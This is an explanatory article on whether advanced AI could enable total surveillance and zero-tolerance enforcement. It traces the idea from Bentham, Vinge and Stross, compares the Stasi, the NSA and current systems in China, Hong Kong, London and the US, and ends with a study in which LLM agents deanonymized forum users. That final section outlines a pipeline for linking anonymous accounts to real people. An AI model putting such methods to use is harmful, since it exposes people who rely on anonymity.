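# Could advanced AI lead to total surveillance and zero tolerance of human deviation?

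## What would total surveillance with zero tolerance be, and where does the idea come from?

Total surveillance with zero tolerance is a hypothetical form of rule in which machines watch nearly everything people do and say, and no violation is tolerated. Science fiction writers developed the modern version of the idea in the 1990s. Legal scholars have since studied a similar idea called "perfect enforcement", and writers on AI now debate whether more capable AI would make this kind of rule feasible.

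Petty offences show better than murder what such a regime would be like, because governments already pursue murderers. A woman walking to her car might cross an empty street against the light and get a jaywalking fine on her phone before she reaches the far kerb. While driving, she gets a second fine for going one mile an hour over the limit. She follows a van too closely, and its bumper camera sends pictures to the highway patrol. At work she tries to email a colleague a PDF of a paywalled article, and the mail program blocks the message. She then commits three more offences by standing in front of a fire exit to talk for a minute, chewing gum, and wearing a jacket that violates an unrepealed city dress code from 1892.

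The gum, the fire exit and the dress code come from *The Panopticon Singularity*, an essay by the British science fiction writer Charles Stross. The speeding fine and the PDF come from *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, by the lawyer Steven Foster in Anchoring Truths. The bumper camera comes from *Future Tense*, a speculative column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Hardly any of these offences would be new, and the woman did most of the same things the Tuesday before without consequence.

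### Watching and punishing

Total surveillance and zero tolerance are separate things. Total surveillance is monitoring that covers nearly everyone's actions and communications nearly all the time, and in which someone or something interprets the records as well as storing them. Zero tolerance is a policy of penalizing or blocking every breach the watcher detects, under which nobody has the discretion to let one pass. A "deviation" is a breach of any rule or norm the watcher cares about, whether or not it is a crime.

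Lawyers use a narrower term, "perfect enforcement". Zittrain (2008) was among the first to use it, in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*. Fallon, in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, defines "perfect enforcement of law" as a government's power to detect and punish every instance of illegal behaviour. This wouldn't strictly need total surveillance. Fallon worries about a detector that reveals the contraband in a bedroom drawer and nothing else about the bedroom. A state with enough such detectors could punish a great many offences while knowing very little about how anyone lives. That might work for drugs or illegal images, but it is hard to see it working for fraud or threats, because whether an act is an offence then depends on the circumstances.

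Surveillance and zero tolerance can each exist without the other. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) gives examples of all four combinations from road traffic. None of these examples is total, since each covers only a stretch of road.

| | No breach passes | Breaches can pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Close watching** | Speed cameras that trigger automatic fines | Licence-plate readers that officers switch off because they produce too many hits |
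| **Little or no watching** | Speed bumps | Jaywalking in the middle of the night with no one in sight |

The plate readers work, but according to Custers, officers frequently turn them off because nobody has time to follow up the alerts. A speed bump, by contrast, slows every car without recording any. Similarly, Stanford CIS (2010) retells a story in which New York City stopped a run of thefts by bolting its litter baskets to the pavement. A city that buys ten thousand cameras has therefore moved up the table, but not necessarily to the left.

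### The four steps of monitoring

"Watching" also covers several tasks. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides automated law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. Its analysis stage includes both finding the suspect and deciding on guilt. These go wrong for different reasons, so a division into four steps is more useful: recording, identifying, interpreting and responding.

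A red-light camera system goes through all four steps. A sensor trips when a car enters the junction after the light has changed, often with a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and the camera photographs the car (recording). Software reads the number plate and looks up the registered owner (identifying). The colour of the light and the position of the car determine whether the car broke the rule (interpreting). A machine prints the ticket and posts it to the owner's address (responding). Hartzog and colleagues describe a version in which the only human involvement is an official's cursory check for errors.

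Each step can fail while the others succeed. The camera may identify the right car but the wrong driver if the owner has lent it out. *The Panopticon Singularity* gives an example of failed interpretation. Your sister asks you to find books about living with AIDS for a friend, you search an online bookshop, and your health insurer gets hold of your browsing records. The records are accurate and they are yours, but the insurer's conclusion about your health is wrong. The plate readers that officers switch off fail only at the last step.

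Red-light violations make total surveillance with zero tolerance look easier than it would be, because a sensor and a clock are enough to identify them. Stross's list of everyday offences also includes a possibly defamatory remark about a colleague in a private email to a friend. To judge that remark, the watcher would need to know who the colleague is, whether the remark is true and whether the writer was joking.

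### From Bentham's prison to Vinge's rattle

The oldest ancestor of the idea is the "panopticon", a building that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed in a series of letters written during a visit to Russia in 1787. Its cells would form a ring around a central tower, from which a jailer could look into any cell at any moment, while the inmates could not tell when anyone was looking. According to The Fortnightly Review, Bentham was inspired by his brother Samuel, who was trying to apply the same principle to factory management on Prince Potemkin's estates. In *Panopticon; or, the Inspection-House*, Bentham offered the design for factories, workhouses, hospitals, madhouses and schools as well as prisons. He spent years in the 1790s trying to build a penitentiary on the plan, but failed.

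The panopticon saves labour because one inspector doesn't have to watch every cell at once, so long as each prisoner behaves as though the inspector might be looking. Under total surveillance, something really would be watching every cell all the time. Zero tolerance is a further addition, since the jailer in a panopticon could be lenient.

The modern version owes most to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge called it "ubiquitous law enforcement" and presented it at a conference on computers and privacy in 1996. *Orwell Checks In on the Valley* (Yackley, 1998) reports that two years later, on a panel in San Jose, he warned that cheap chips could let government seem less invasive while it owned a piece of every processor. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) depicts an extreme case. In a passage reproduced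 on the quotation site Quotewise, a character learns that a government has chosen ubiquitous law enforcement, so that every embedded computer, "down to a child's rattle", now serves the state.

The same novel also describes the sensors that go with it. Regehr's *Sensor Network Technology in Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky*, a computer scientist's reading of the book, explains their design. They are black specks about a millimetre long that drift on indoor air currents, run on weak microwave pulses and film in every direction. They come with at least three versions of their manual, some of which don't fully disclose what the specks can do, because the makers may need to trick somebody into installing them.

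Vinge is best known for a different idea, the Singularity, the hypothesised point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. AI that outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive work is now usually called superintelligence. In an interview with Prometheus (1999), a libertarian science fiction newsletter, Vinge said the crux was that either we or something we make becomes a good deal smarter than we are, after which the future is unknowable.

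In Vinge's account, people could impose ubiquitous law enforcement on other people with fairly ordinary computers, without a superintelligence to do the policing. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) sets out four scenarios for the future of computing. In three of them, hardware progress crashes, levels off or continues to the Singularity. The fourth is ubiquitous law enforcement, which requires only a few more years of better hardware and some "spectacular (and malignant)" improvements in software. Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* is even set in a region of space where superhuman minds can't exist.

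Vinge also doubted that such control would win. In *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview with Reason, Vinge saw an "implacable government interest" in building controls into computers, and thought Hollywood, writers' unions and temperance groups each had their own reasons for making people behave. But a modern economy depends on millions of happy and creative people, who need at least the illusion of freedom, and Vinge thought that illusion might have to be very close to real freedom. Vinge (2010) noted that until about 1984 most people expected technology to serve tyranny, as in Orwell's novel. A growing number then expected computer networks to put individuals above the state, but the fear of control came back from the late 1990s. Vinge's own guess was that the outcome would be "none of the above".

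### Stross and the manpower limit

Stross wrote *The Panopticon Singularity* in early 2002 for an issue of the *Whole Earth Review* devoted to the Singularity. The magazine folded before the issue came out. Stross later put the essay online, and Boing Boing featured it in a January 2004 post titled *Panopticon Singularity*.

The title borrows Vinge's word, but Vinge's Singularity is about intelligence, while Stross's is a situation in which processes outside human control determine what people do. His example is smoking cannabis, which was illegal in Britain in 2002, though an estimated 30 percent of the population had done it. After a panopticon singularity, it would be "not only illegal but impossible". Stross allows that Vinge's Singularity could also happen, and that either might hasten or suppress the other.

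Stross doesn't keep to this definition throughout the essay. Near the end, people go to labour camps for smoking a joint, and over half the population is sent there sooner or later, so offences must still be possible. Stross is describing two regimes, one that punishes every breach and another in which breaches cannot occur. The legal philosopher Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, illustrates the difference with a car. A driver can still take a speed bump too fast, at the risk of damaging the car, but cannot choose to speed if a control module holds the car to the limit. Günther calls a society without deviant behaviour a false ideal, and traces the wish for it to the eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet, who hoped to use probability theory to improve laws. Zero tolerance as defined above covers both regimes, though they would feel very different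 to live in.

Stross's main argument is that machines remove the limits that staffing puts on surveillance. The police states of the twentieth century relied on people to watch other people. As a secret police force grows, the work of coordinating its officers eventually cancels the gains from adding more, and the force takes workers the rest of the economy needs. An agency that uses machines can extend its network by adding more of them, and because the price of integrated circuits falls exponentially, it can watch more every year on a fixed budget.

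*The Panopticon Singularity* goes further and suggests that the efficiency of a machine network may grow as a power of the number of its monitoring points. Stross gives the example of email, where a tap on one server catches only that server's users, while taps on the largest internet providers catch virtually everybody. This example supports a slightly different claim, that the gain depends on where the taps are.

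Stross has proved right about price. In the essay, Stross counted over two million cameras watching sixty million people in Britain, and two years later updated the figure to four million, or one camera for every fifteen people. In 2015, Hartzog and colleagues cited a 300-pound security robot that scanned 1,500 number plates a minute at an estimated $6.25 an hour, a dollar below the American federal minimum wage.

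All of this, however, concerns only recording and identifying. Stross conceded that interpreting the data was hard, since for every terrorist discussing a plot, a million other people were gossiping about the same subject. In 2002, that job still needed human readers. Responding also mostly needed people, as the unwatched alerts from the plate readers show. The manpower limit had shifted to the steps that machines couldn't yet do, and how far the argument applies today depends on how many of those steps AI can take over.

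### Brin's answer

David Brin, another science fiction writer, sat on the same San Jose panel as Vinge in 1998, the year Brin's book *The Transparent Society* came out. Brin accepts most of the forecast but rejects the usual remedy, proposing instead that citizens watch the people who watch them. According to *EIV. Truths to Power* (2005), a critical reading of the book, he wants people to embrace ubiquitous surveillance and demand that everyone have access to what it gathers.

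The reasoning is clearest in *Omniveillance and Ubiquitous Law Enforcement* (Brin, 2015). Brin argues that a law forbidding the powerful to snoop binds them only if they are already accountable enough to obey laws; otherwise they will pretend to comply and carry on. Accountability therefore has to come before privacy, and it comes from being able to see what the powerful are doing. Brin also quotes an opponent, the Dutch writer Hans de Zwart, who expects cameras and sensors to give the authorities the means to enforce "absolute compliance" and so doubts that watching them back will help much. Brin replies that de Zwart, by exposing surveillance in an article, is doing what Brin recommends. That is a fair point, but it doesn't answer the objection, because exposure works on officials who still have reason to fear the public, and de Zwart's point was that they might stop having one.

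Brin's proposal also addresses only who watches. In the sketch in Communications of the ACM, the watchers are mostly private citizens with cameras in their cars and glasses, who share their recordings with the police, landlords and one another. Everyone can track everyone else, and still "nobody gets away with anything". Reciprocal transparency might well restrain a corrupt police chief, but it would not help the woman with the chewing gum.

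### The four claims

A writer turning these stories into a forecast has to establish four claims, and supporting one does not support the others.

The first is that everything can be detected, which requires recording, identification and interpretation to work on nearly everyone, in private emails as well as at red lights. The second is that someone wants to detect it. Vinge named governments and many interest groups, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has since described a "High-tech Panopticon" whose purpose would be to prevent catastrophe. But wanting to stop terrorists does not imply wanting to detect minor offences, such as those involving gum.

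The third claim is that someone or something acts on every breach it detects. Some officers switch off their plate readers, which is a small piece of evidence against this claim, and Stross pointed out that legislators have never written laws expecting to catch everyone. The last claim is that the arrangement becomes locked in, meaning that the people living under it can no longer change it. Vinge's fiction gives little support to this claim, because in the chain of events that Regehr draws from *A Deepness in the Sky*, cheap sensors lead to ubiquitous surveillance, then to a police state, and finally to the collapse of the society that built it.

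## How much can governments see today, and how much could they see before AI?

By the late 1980s, East Germany's secret police could tap up to 4,000 phone calls at once, but they had far too few staff to analyse what people said. Other governments have since had the same problem, because machines made recording cheap long before they could interpret what they recorded. AI has only recently begun to help interpret it. The table compares seven systems by the four steps of monitoring.

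| System | Recording | Identifying | Interpreting | Responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stasi, East Germany, 1980s | Informers, opened letters, phone taps | Names, addresses, handwriting | Officers, far too few of them | Trials, mostly of people trying to leave; secret harassment of dissidents |
| NSA, United States, 2013 | Phone and internet data in bulk | Phone numbers and accounts | Analysts, for a small part of the data | Very few known cases |
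| Chinese camera networks | Streets, and much of the countryside | Faces, phones, identity cards | Mostly officials and informants; newer cameras flag crowds and trespassers | Close watching of people on official lists |
| Xinjiang police platform | Cameras, phones, medical and utility records | Faces and other biometrics | Simple rules | Mass detention |
| Hong Kong's SmartView | About 11,000 cameras | Face search since November 2026 | Officers review what the software flags | More than 2,800 arrests since 2024 |
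| London's live facial recognition | Passers-by at chosen sites, a few hours at a time | Faces, against a list of about 17,000 | Very little, since police choose the list beforehand | One arrest for every few thousand faces |
| American number-plate readers | Cars in more than 6,000 cities | Plates | Officers, often with outdated databases | No reliable count |

### The Stasi

East Germany had about 16.5 million people. By 1988, its Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to the BStU, the agency that looked after the Stasi's files after reunification. That is about one employee for every 180 inhabitants. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs that puts the informers at about one in a hundred inhabitants. Staff and informers together came to roughly one in sixty.

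Many Stasi informers did little listening. The largest group by task, some 90,000, kept watch over their own workplaces or fields, according to a reader on the Stasi from the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive. About 30,000 lent the Stasi a flat, a phone or a letterbox for secret contacts. Fewer than 4,000 worked inside circles that the Stasi considered hostile, and they did the most damage to the opposition. The Stasi also dropped informers who had nothing to report.

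The leadership wanted so many informers because the Stasi had completely failed to foresee the uprising of 17 June 1953. Open disagreement was a crime, so people hid what they thought, and the state could find out only by having someone at the pub table or the family party.

A shortage of staff limited how much mail the Stasi could read. Its mail-opening department had a little over 500 employees in Berlin and about three times as many in the districts. They worked in closed-off rooms in post offices and picked out letters by address, handwriting or appearance. They opened them with steam, resealed them with glue and pressure, and tried to get them back into the post within twelve hours. By the 1980s, the Leipzig district alone had machines that could process up to 1,000 letters a shift. An internal Stasi thesis put a single reader's output at 800 letters a day. Arno Polzin, who wrote the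 Bundesarchiv's chapter on the subject, finds this hard to believe, since the letters came in all kinds of handwriting and the list of things to look for kept growing. The districts also lacked the staff to run such machines at full capacity and evaluate the letters' contents.

An official at the Stasi archive told RFE/RL (2002), an American-funded broadcaster, that the department read up to 90,000 letters a day across the country. That is about 45 per employee, which is possible, though many employees must have been sorting and resealing letters instead of reading them.

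Phone taps had the same problem. The department for domestic calls had just over 1,000 employees, and it tapped only people or numbers that other departments had named. If it had ever used all 4,000 taps at once, each employee would have had to follow about four conversations around the clock. Employees also had to maintain the equipment, and the late shift at a listening post in East Berlin's State Library had a set time for cleaning the tape recorder heads.

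The Stasi could, however, watch a few people extremely closely. When Hamburg's football team played Dynamo Berlin in 1982, the Stasi surrounded 300 visitors from West Germany with 1,284 of its own staff. Even surveillance this close had gaps. The following year, two Dynamo players fled to the West German embassy in Belgrade when no one was watching them on a shopping trip, although the Stasi's chief, Erich Mielke, was the club's patron.

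Detection led to a trial less often than the Stasi's reputation suggests. In 1988, courts tried 2,572 people on the basis of its investigations, or about one for every 35 full-time employees. They convicted 1,173 of them of crossing the border illegally, and many of the others had applied too persistently to emigrate. In the 1950s, the Stasi arrested people almost automatically once it had confirmed a suspicion. By the 1980s, the government cared more about its reputation abroad and rarely prosecuted members of the opposition, whom the Stasi preferred to discredit in secret. The Stasi therefore became more reluctant to prosecute its opponents as it grew, for reasons unrelated to how much it could see. Its reports did not always have much effect either. In November 1989, Mielke complained to parliament that the leadership had often ignored them.

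The Stasi's staff and informers could watch anyone in East Germany, and the distrust this caused outlasted the state. But they could not watch nearly everyone nearly all the time, even though the Stasi had far more people for the job, relative to population, than any other force in the table. The BStU overstates their reach when it writes that they made it possible to keep all of East German society under total surveillance.

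### The NSA

In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden revealed how much phone and internet data the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting. Its director at the time, Keith Alexander, wanted to "collect it all". Unlike the Stasi, which had to decide whose line to tap before it started recording, the NSA could copy data first and search it later.

Ball, who worked on the Guardian's Snowden reporting, argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that this ambition exceeded the government's ability to analyse so much data. When Congress asked what the mass collection had achieved, according to Ball, the agency could show only that the system had helped catch one donation of $8,500 to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab.

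One donation doesn't prove that analysis was the weak step. Terrorist plots are rare, so even an agency with unlimited analysts might have found only a handful, and some of the NSA's successes may have stayed secret. Still, the NSA had solved the problem of getting hold of messages, which took up most of the Stasi's labour, and it had little to show for it. Probably nobody looked at the data on most of the people in its databases. Similarly, Ball notes that London is full of cameras but nobody watches the footage, even when a bicycle is stolen in front of one and the victim wants them to.

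### China's cameras and the people behind them

China has the world's largest camera network, but its size is uncertain. Estimates run to hundreds of millions of cameras, and it is hard to tell from a total how many work, recognise faces or connect to a police station. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, says in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) that nearly all coverage of the high-tech system relies on procurement records. These records show what hardware the authorities bought, but how the system works is a closely guarded secret.

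In *The Sentinel State* (Kuo, 2024), an interview named after his book, Pei compares the network's two programmes, Skynet and Sharp Eyes. Skynet dates from the mid-2000s, before facial recognition was good enough to use. It covers cities, and only the police have access. Sharp Eyes began in 2016 with better technology, and a large part of it covers the countryside. Local party committees run it, while local government bodies, businesses and housing estates build and pay for many of its parts, so it may be less advanced and less secure than Skynet.

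For the book, Pei spent years collecting scraps of information from local governments' yearbooks and police histories. Pei concluded that Chinese surveillance relies mainly on labour and organisation, with technology second. China spreads the work among ordinary police, universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees rather than relying on an enormous secret police. Pei estimates that the main domestic agency has at most about 100,000 agents, whereas a force as large relative to the population as the Stasi would need 8.4 million.

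It also has informers, nominally about as many per head as East Germany had. In *Professor Minxin Pei on his book "The Sentinel State"* (Behuniak, 2024), Pei estimates that there are up to 15 million, or about one percent of the population. Local reports suggest that some 60 percent of them never supply any information, which would leave around six million who do. Only about a quarter of what they supply goes any further. Pei thinks even the inactive ones help the party, because people who suspect an informer among their colleagues find it harder to organise.

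All these people concentrate on a small part of the population. The police keep a list called Key Population, which covers roughly five million people. Most are drug users or former convicts, who stay on the list for five years after their release, and only about 3 percent count as political threats. Local authorities keep a second list, Key Individuals, which is more political and includes frequent petitioners, former soldiers and members of banned religious groups. When someone on the second list travels, the system detects the trip and alerts the police at the destination. Together the lists cover between 7 and 13 million people, slightly under one percent of the population.

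The machines are good at identifying a listed person at a railway station, but it takes people to find out what that person is up to. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch a single target. Doing this for everyone on both lists would take something like 50 million watchers, and China has about two million uniformed police. The police dislike even the routine checks on the first list, which involve a lot of visits and paperwork.

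The cameras also miss a lot, because they mainly show what people do in public and a target can wear a mask. Targets can avoid phone tracking by leaving their phones at home. Facial recognition cameras also need constant cleaning, according to China Leadership Monitor's interview. Local governments pay about 85 percent of the cost of domestic security, and many are short of money.

### The 2026 upgrade

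China is trying to automate more of the interpretation of its surveillance footage. The Financial Times analysed the new systems in May 2026, and the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported its findings. The existing network has outdated equipment, incompatible software and few AI functions. To find a person in old footage, an officer needed a matching picture or had to look through the recordings. With the latest products from Hikvision, the largest maker of surveillance cameras, the officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the relevant clips.

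The new cameras also raise alerts unprompted. Their makers trained them to detect erratic driving, crowds, trespassing and signs that someone may be about to attempt suicide, such as lingering near a bridge. In 2024, after a series of random street attacks, the minister of public security ordered police forces to modernise and move towards "predictive" policing. Pei told the newspaper that the old system was reactive and bad at guessing the intentions of people nobody was explicitly watching. An attacker who had never petitioned or been to prison would probably not have been on either list.

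The upgrade is modest so far. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which reported the same analysis, the first generation of cameras cost around 300 billion yuan, while the recent tenders range from 1 to 10 million yuan each. Local governments therefore seem to be adding AI to the old network rather than replacing it. One local government set aside 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour. The first installations are in dense city districts and near military and government buildings.

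A camera that detects a crowd barely interprets the scene, since someone still has to look to tell whether it's a protest or a queue for concert tickets. Searching footage by text is probably the bigger change. It removes the hours of viewing that used to make most footage useless, and it works even on people no official had thought to watch.

A 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, warned that AI allowed the Chinese government to "pre-emptively suppress dissent", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*. China does suppress dissent in advance, which Pei calls preventive repression and considers the main purpose of its surveillance apparatus. But according to Pei's evidence from 2024, informers and officials were still doing most of it.

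### Xinjiang and Moscow

Xinjiang, in China's far west, is where the state has come closest to watching everyone. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) uses leaked material, investigations and official documents to compare six government AI systems, including Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The police use this platform to monitor the Uyghur minority. It combines biometric, medical and location data with people's electricity and water use and their digital communications. It also connects to a database of second-hand cars. Officials can add their own reports, for instance that a resident has donated to a mosque.

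Sania and colleagues found that, despite the amount of data, simple rules determined whom to detain, with no machine learning involved in that step. The outcome was mass detention, based partly on arbitrary indicators that included emotions, changes in facial expression and the state of a person's skin pores.

Poor interpretation of what they collected held back the Stasi and the NSA because they were looking for particular things, such as a spy or a terrorist plot. A government that is content to detain large numbers of people who have done nothing doesn't need to understand what it records, so poor interpretation leads it to punish people wrongly instead of limiting whom it can punish. Xinjiang is therefore a poor example of zero tolerance in the strict sense, since the rules there picked out traits and habits that mostly had little to do with any offence.

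In Moscow, the analysis is also simple, but the response is narrower. The metro introduced its Sfera system as a convenient way to pay by face. By 2022, police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported being arrested ahead of major holidays, when they had not yet done anything. Police could make these arrests with a list of past protesters and a camera at the turnstile, without working out what passengers were planning.

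### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is at an earlier stage. On 16 November 2026, its police added AI facial recognition to SmartView, a camera network they launched in 2024. The Straits Times reports about 5,000 police cameras, which the police credit with helping to solve nearly 2,200 cases and make more than 2,800 arrests. The police plan to have 60,000 cameras by 2028. Other reports give a current total of more than 10,000 because they include about 6,000 feeds from other public bodies, as The Standard's *Police to activate facial recognition on SmartView security cameras next week* (2026) explains.

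Nearly all of the 2,800 arrests must predate the network-wide use of facial recognition, so they show what ordinary cameras can do when officers review the footage. The numbers were already rising fast. In October 2025, NDTV's *Hong Kong To Have 60,000 Surveillance Cameras With AI Facial Recognition* (2025) reported just under 4,000 cameras, a little over 400 cases and 787 arrests. Over the following thirteen months, the number of police cameras grew by about a quarter and the number of cases grew fivefold. Officers may have learned to use the footage better, or the police may have begun to credit cases to it more readily.

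According to The Standard's *Hong Kong police to introduce AI facial recognition to Smart View surveillance* (2026), officers who have a suspect's picture can use the new software to search past footage and see where the person has been. They can also track someone live, which the police say is mainly for missing people, such as elderly residents with dementia. Because facial recognition needs so much computing power, the police will not run it on every camera at once, but will move the capacity to the cameras that matter for a case.

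Zhao (2026) reports in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that the police have announced further restrictions. Only a small number of trained officers may use the face search, they need a supervisor's approval each time, and officers must review anything the software flags before acting on it. The police will delete footage after 31 days and face data after 180 days. These are the force's own promises. Its commissioner declined to say whether a mask would defeat the system.

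Even with 60,000 cameras, Hong Kong would have only about one for every 125 residents. Stross's figure for Britain in 2004 was one for every fifteen, though most of those were presumably private cameras that police could not search remotely. Hong Kong's plan is more intrusive because the cameras are connected. The police also want to connect cameras in shopping malls, including at least four malls before the end of 2026, so that officers can view the footage without visiting to request it.

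### London

Cameras can film a Londoner several hundred times a day, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Far fewer of those cameras can identify the person they film. The Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition, in which cameras on a van or a lamppost compare each passing face with a list of about 17,000 people. The police draw up the list less than 24 hours beforehand, and the system deletes any face that doesn't match.

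The cameras raise few false alerts. In the year to September 2025, they scanned more than three million faces and raised ten. The police say that no false alert has led to an arrest, although in 2024 officers detained Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, after the system misidentified him. The count of false alerts does not include cases where the system failed to recognise a wanted person.

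Few scans lead to an arrest. In a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, the system scanned 470,000 faces and contributed to 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (2026). In Westminster, where the crowds include more tourists, Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports 147 arrests from over a million faces in 2025, or about one for every 7,000. Even a correct alert may not lead to an arrest. When Reuters visited an operation in Victoria, officers stopped a man, asked him a few questions and let him go because the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not a warrant.

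The fixed cameras in Croydon were on for roughly 2 percent of the time. The police made 173 arrests in six months, one for every 35 minutes of use, which implies about 100 hours of operation. The cameras run only when officers are there to act on the alerts. This keeps the number of detections close to the number that officers can handle, which was not the case with Custers's plate readers.

Police use of facial recognition is expanding. In May 2026, the police used the system at a protest for the first time, on the approaches to an anti-immigration march. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports that they plan to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The national government wants to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Tony Blair in an interview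 that as justice minister she had hoped to use AI to do what Bentham had tried to do with the panopticon, so that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times".

The police forces that would have to do this are less well equipped. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026) reports, citing a government paper, that the 43 forces of England and Wales each make their own technology decisions and struggle with ageing systems, manual processes and poor data. The government hopes AI will take over work such as analysing camera footage and preparing case files, freeing six million police hours a year. If it does, officers could use some of those hours to follow up more alerts.

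### The United States

In the United States, private companies and local customers have built much of the network. Flock Safety sells number-plate cameras to police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations. Sania and colleagues report that Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities and connect to national police databases. The cameras record every passing car, including those of people who aren't suspected of anything, and officers can later search the records for a plate.

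A plate identifies a car and not its driver, as with the red-light camera. Many of the databases are also out of date or wrong, so an officer may stop a driver over a problem that no longer exists. Officers have to log a reason for each search, but investigations found that the reasons were often vague, which makes audits ineffective and makes it very hard to tell how many searches led to an arrest or any other result.

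Sania and colleagues argue that such a patchwork has dangers of its own, because nobody is clearly responsible for it. Private customers own the data they collect and generally face looser rules than the police. They let federal agencies get around state laws on license plate data by sharing it informally. Towns that object can cancel their contracts, but this removes only their own cameras.

Federal agencies also buy data in bulk, which is legal. Ball describes how this can unmask an anonymous social media account. If its owner once connected it to a shop to get a discount, or used it to log in to a delivery service, the purchased records may link it to a real name and perhaps a home address. The agency doesn't have to record anything itself, because companies have already done so for commercial reasons. Someone who has never linked their account to another service will be much harder to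 find this way.

Ball then imagines federal agents using such data, together with AI personas in private chat groups, to stop a protest before it begins. Ball presents this scenario as hypothetical, but claims that the technology for it already exists and that all-pervasive surveillance is now "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone".

### The distance to total surveillance

Ball may well be right that no further invention is needed, but cost can still be a serious obstacle. Hong Kong, a rich city, can't yet run facial recognition on all of its few thousand police cameras at once. London turns its cameras on only when it has officers to spare. China has been building its network for two decades, and its local governments already struggle to pay for upkeep.

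The most watched places have got furthest with recording. In a large Chinese city or central London, a person walking through the main streets on an ordinary day can expect cameras to film most of the trip. Identification is catching up quickly, although in London it still happens in only a few places for a few hours at a time. Neither step reaches far indoors. Total surveillance as defined earlier includes communications as well as movements, and a street camera doesn't pick up what a couple say in their kitchen. Of the present-day systems described here, only Xinjiang's clearly combines street cameras with the contents of phones and records from people's homes for a large part of a population, and its interpretation of that data is crude.

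According to Pei's research, China's surveillance system works well with slightly under one percent of the population on its lists. Pei thinks a second percent could overwhelm it, because each additional person needs officials and informers as well as cameras. On that rough estimate, the most elaborate surveillance state in the world could closely watch about one person in fifty at most, and would struggle to do that.

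## What could advanced AI add to a government's power to watch?

Pei's ceiling of about one person in fifty comes from the number of people it takes to watch one person closely. If AI did most of that work, the ceiling would rise.

Like Stross, some writers on AI start from cost, which they say has protected privacy as much as the law has. They think cheap machine intelligence would remove that protection. Recording would become more worthwhile, because software could use the results. Processing would become cheaper, and if a model can review a person's phone records for pennies, it may make sense to check a hundred times as many people. Software could also find things in a record that only an expert could have found before. The law may not offer much protection either, since people's sense of what counts as a reasonable search depends on what they are used to.

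Researchers have tested parts of this argument since 2025, mostly the parts about identifying people and interpreting what they write. There is much less evidence on recording and responding.

### Recording

AI needs a microphone to pick up a conversation in a kitchen, so its effect on recording is mostly indirect. A government has more reason to collect speech and footage once AI can analyze them.

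In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei writes that the US constitution would probably not stop the government from recording all conversations in public, such as those on a street corner. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Until recently, such recordings would have been of little use because there was too much talk to sort through. AI could transcribe and interpret all of it, and build a picture of the loyalties of many or most citizens. This is a projection, but only the interpretation would be new, since cheap microphones have existed for a long time.

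Chatbot conversations are also a new kind of record. People tell chatbots things they might not post anywhere, and companies, not governments, hold the records at first.

### Linking anonymous accounts to people

Online, a false name has given most people fairly good protection, because an investigator needed hours to work out who was behind an account. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, can read and summarise text and answer questions about it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could do the investigator's job.

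The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and stripped out names, links and handles. The researchers then gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users, or 67 percent, and about 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

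They also built a system for searching a large pool of accounts. Starting from a LinkedIn profile, it looked for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News users:

1. A model condenses each user's posts into a short biography.
2. Software turns the biographies into lists of numbers and picks the 100 that are closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A cheap model chooses the likeliest of the 100, or none.
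4. A stronger model checks the choice and states how confident it is.

When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99 percent of the system's answers were right, the system found 45 percent of the matches. An older statistical method, which other researchers had used to identify people in a set of anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent at the same threshold.

A government would have to search a much larger pool. With a looser threshold, at which 90 percent of its answers were right, the system found 68 percent of matches among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. If this trend continued, it would find about 27 percent among 100 million, though nobody has tried a search that large.

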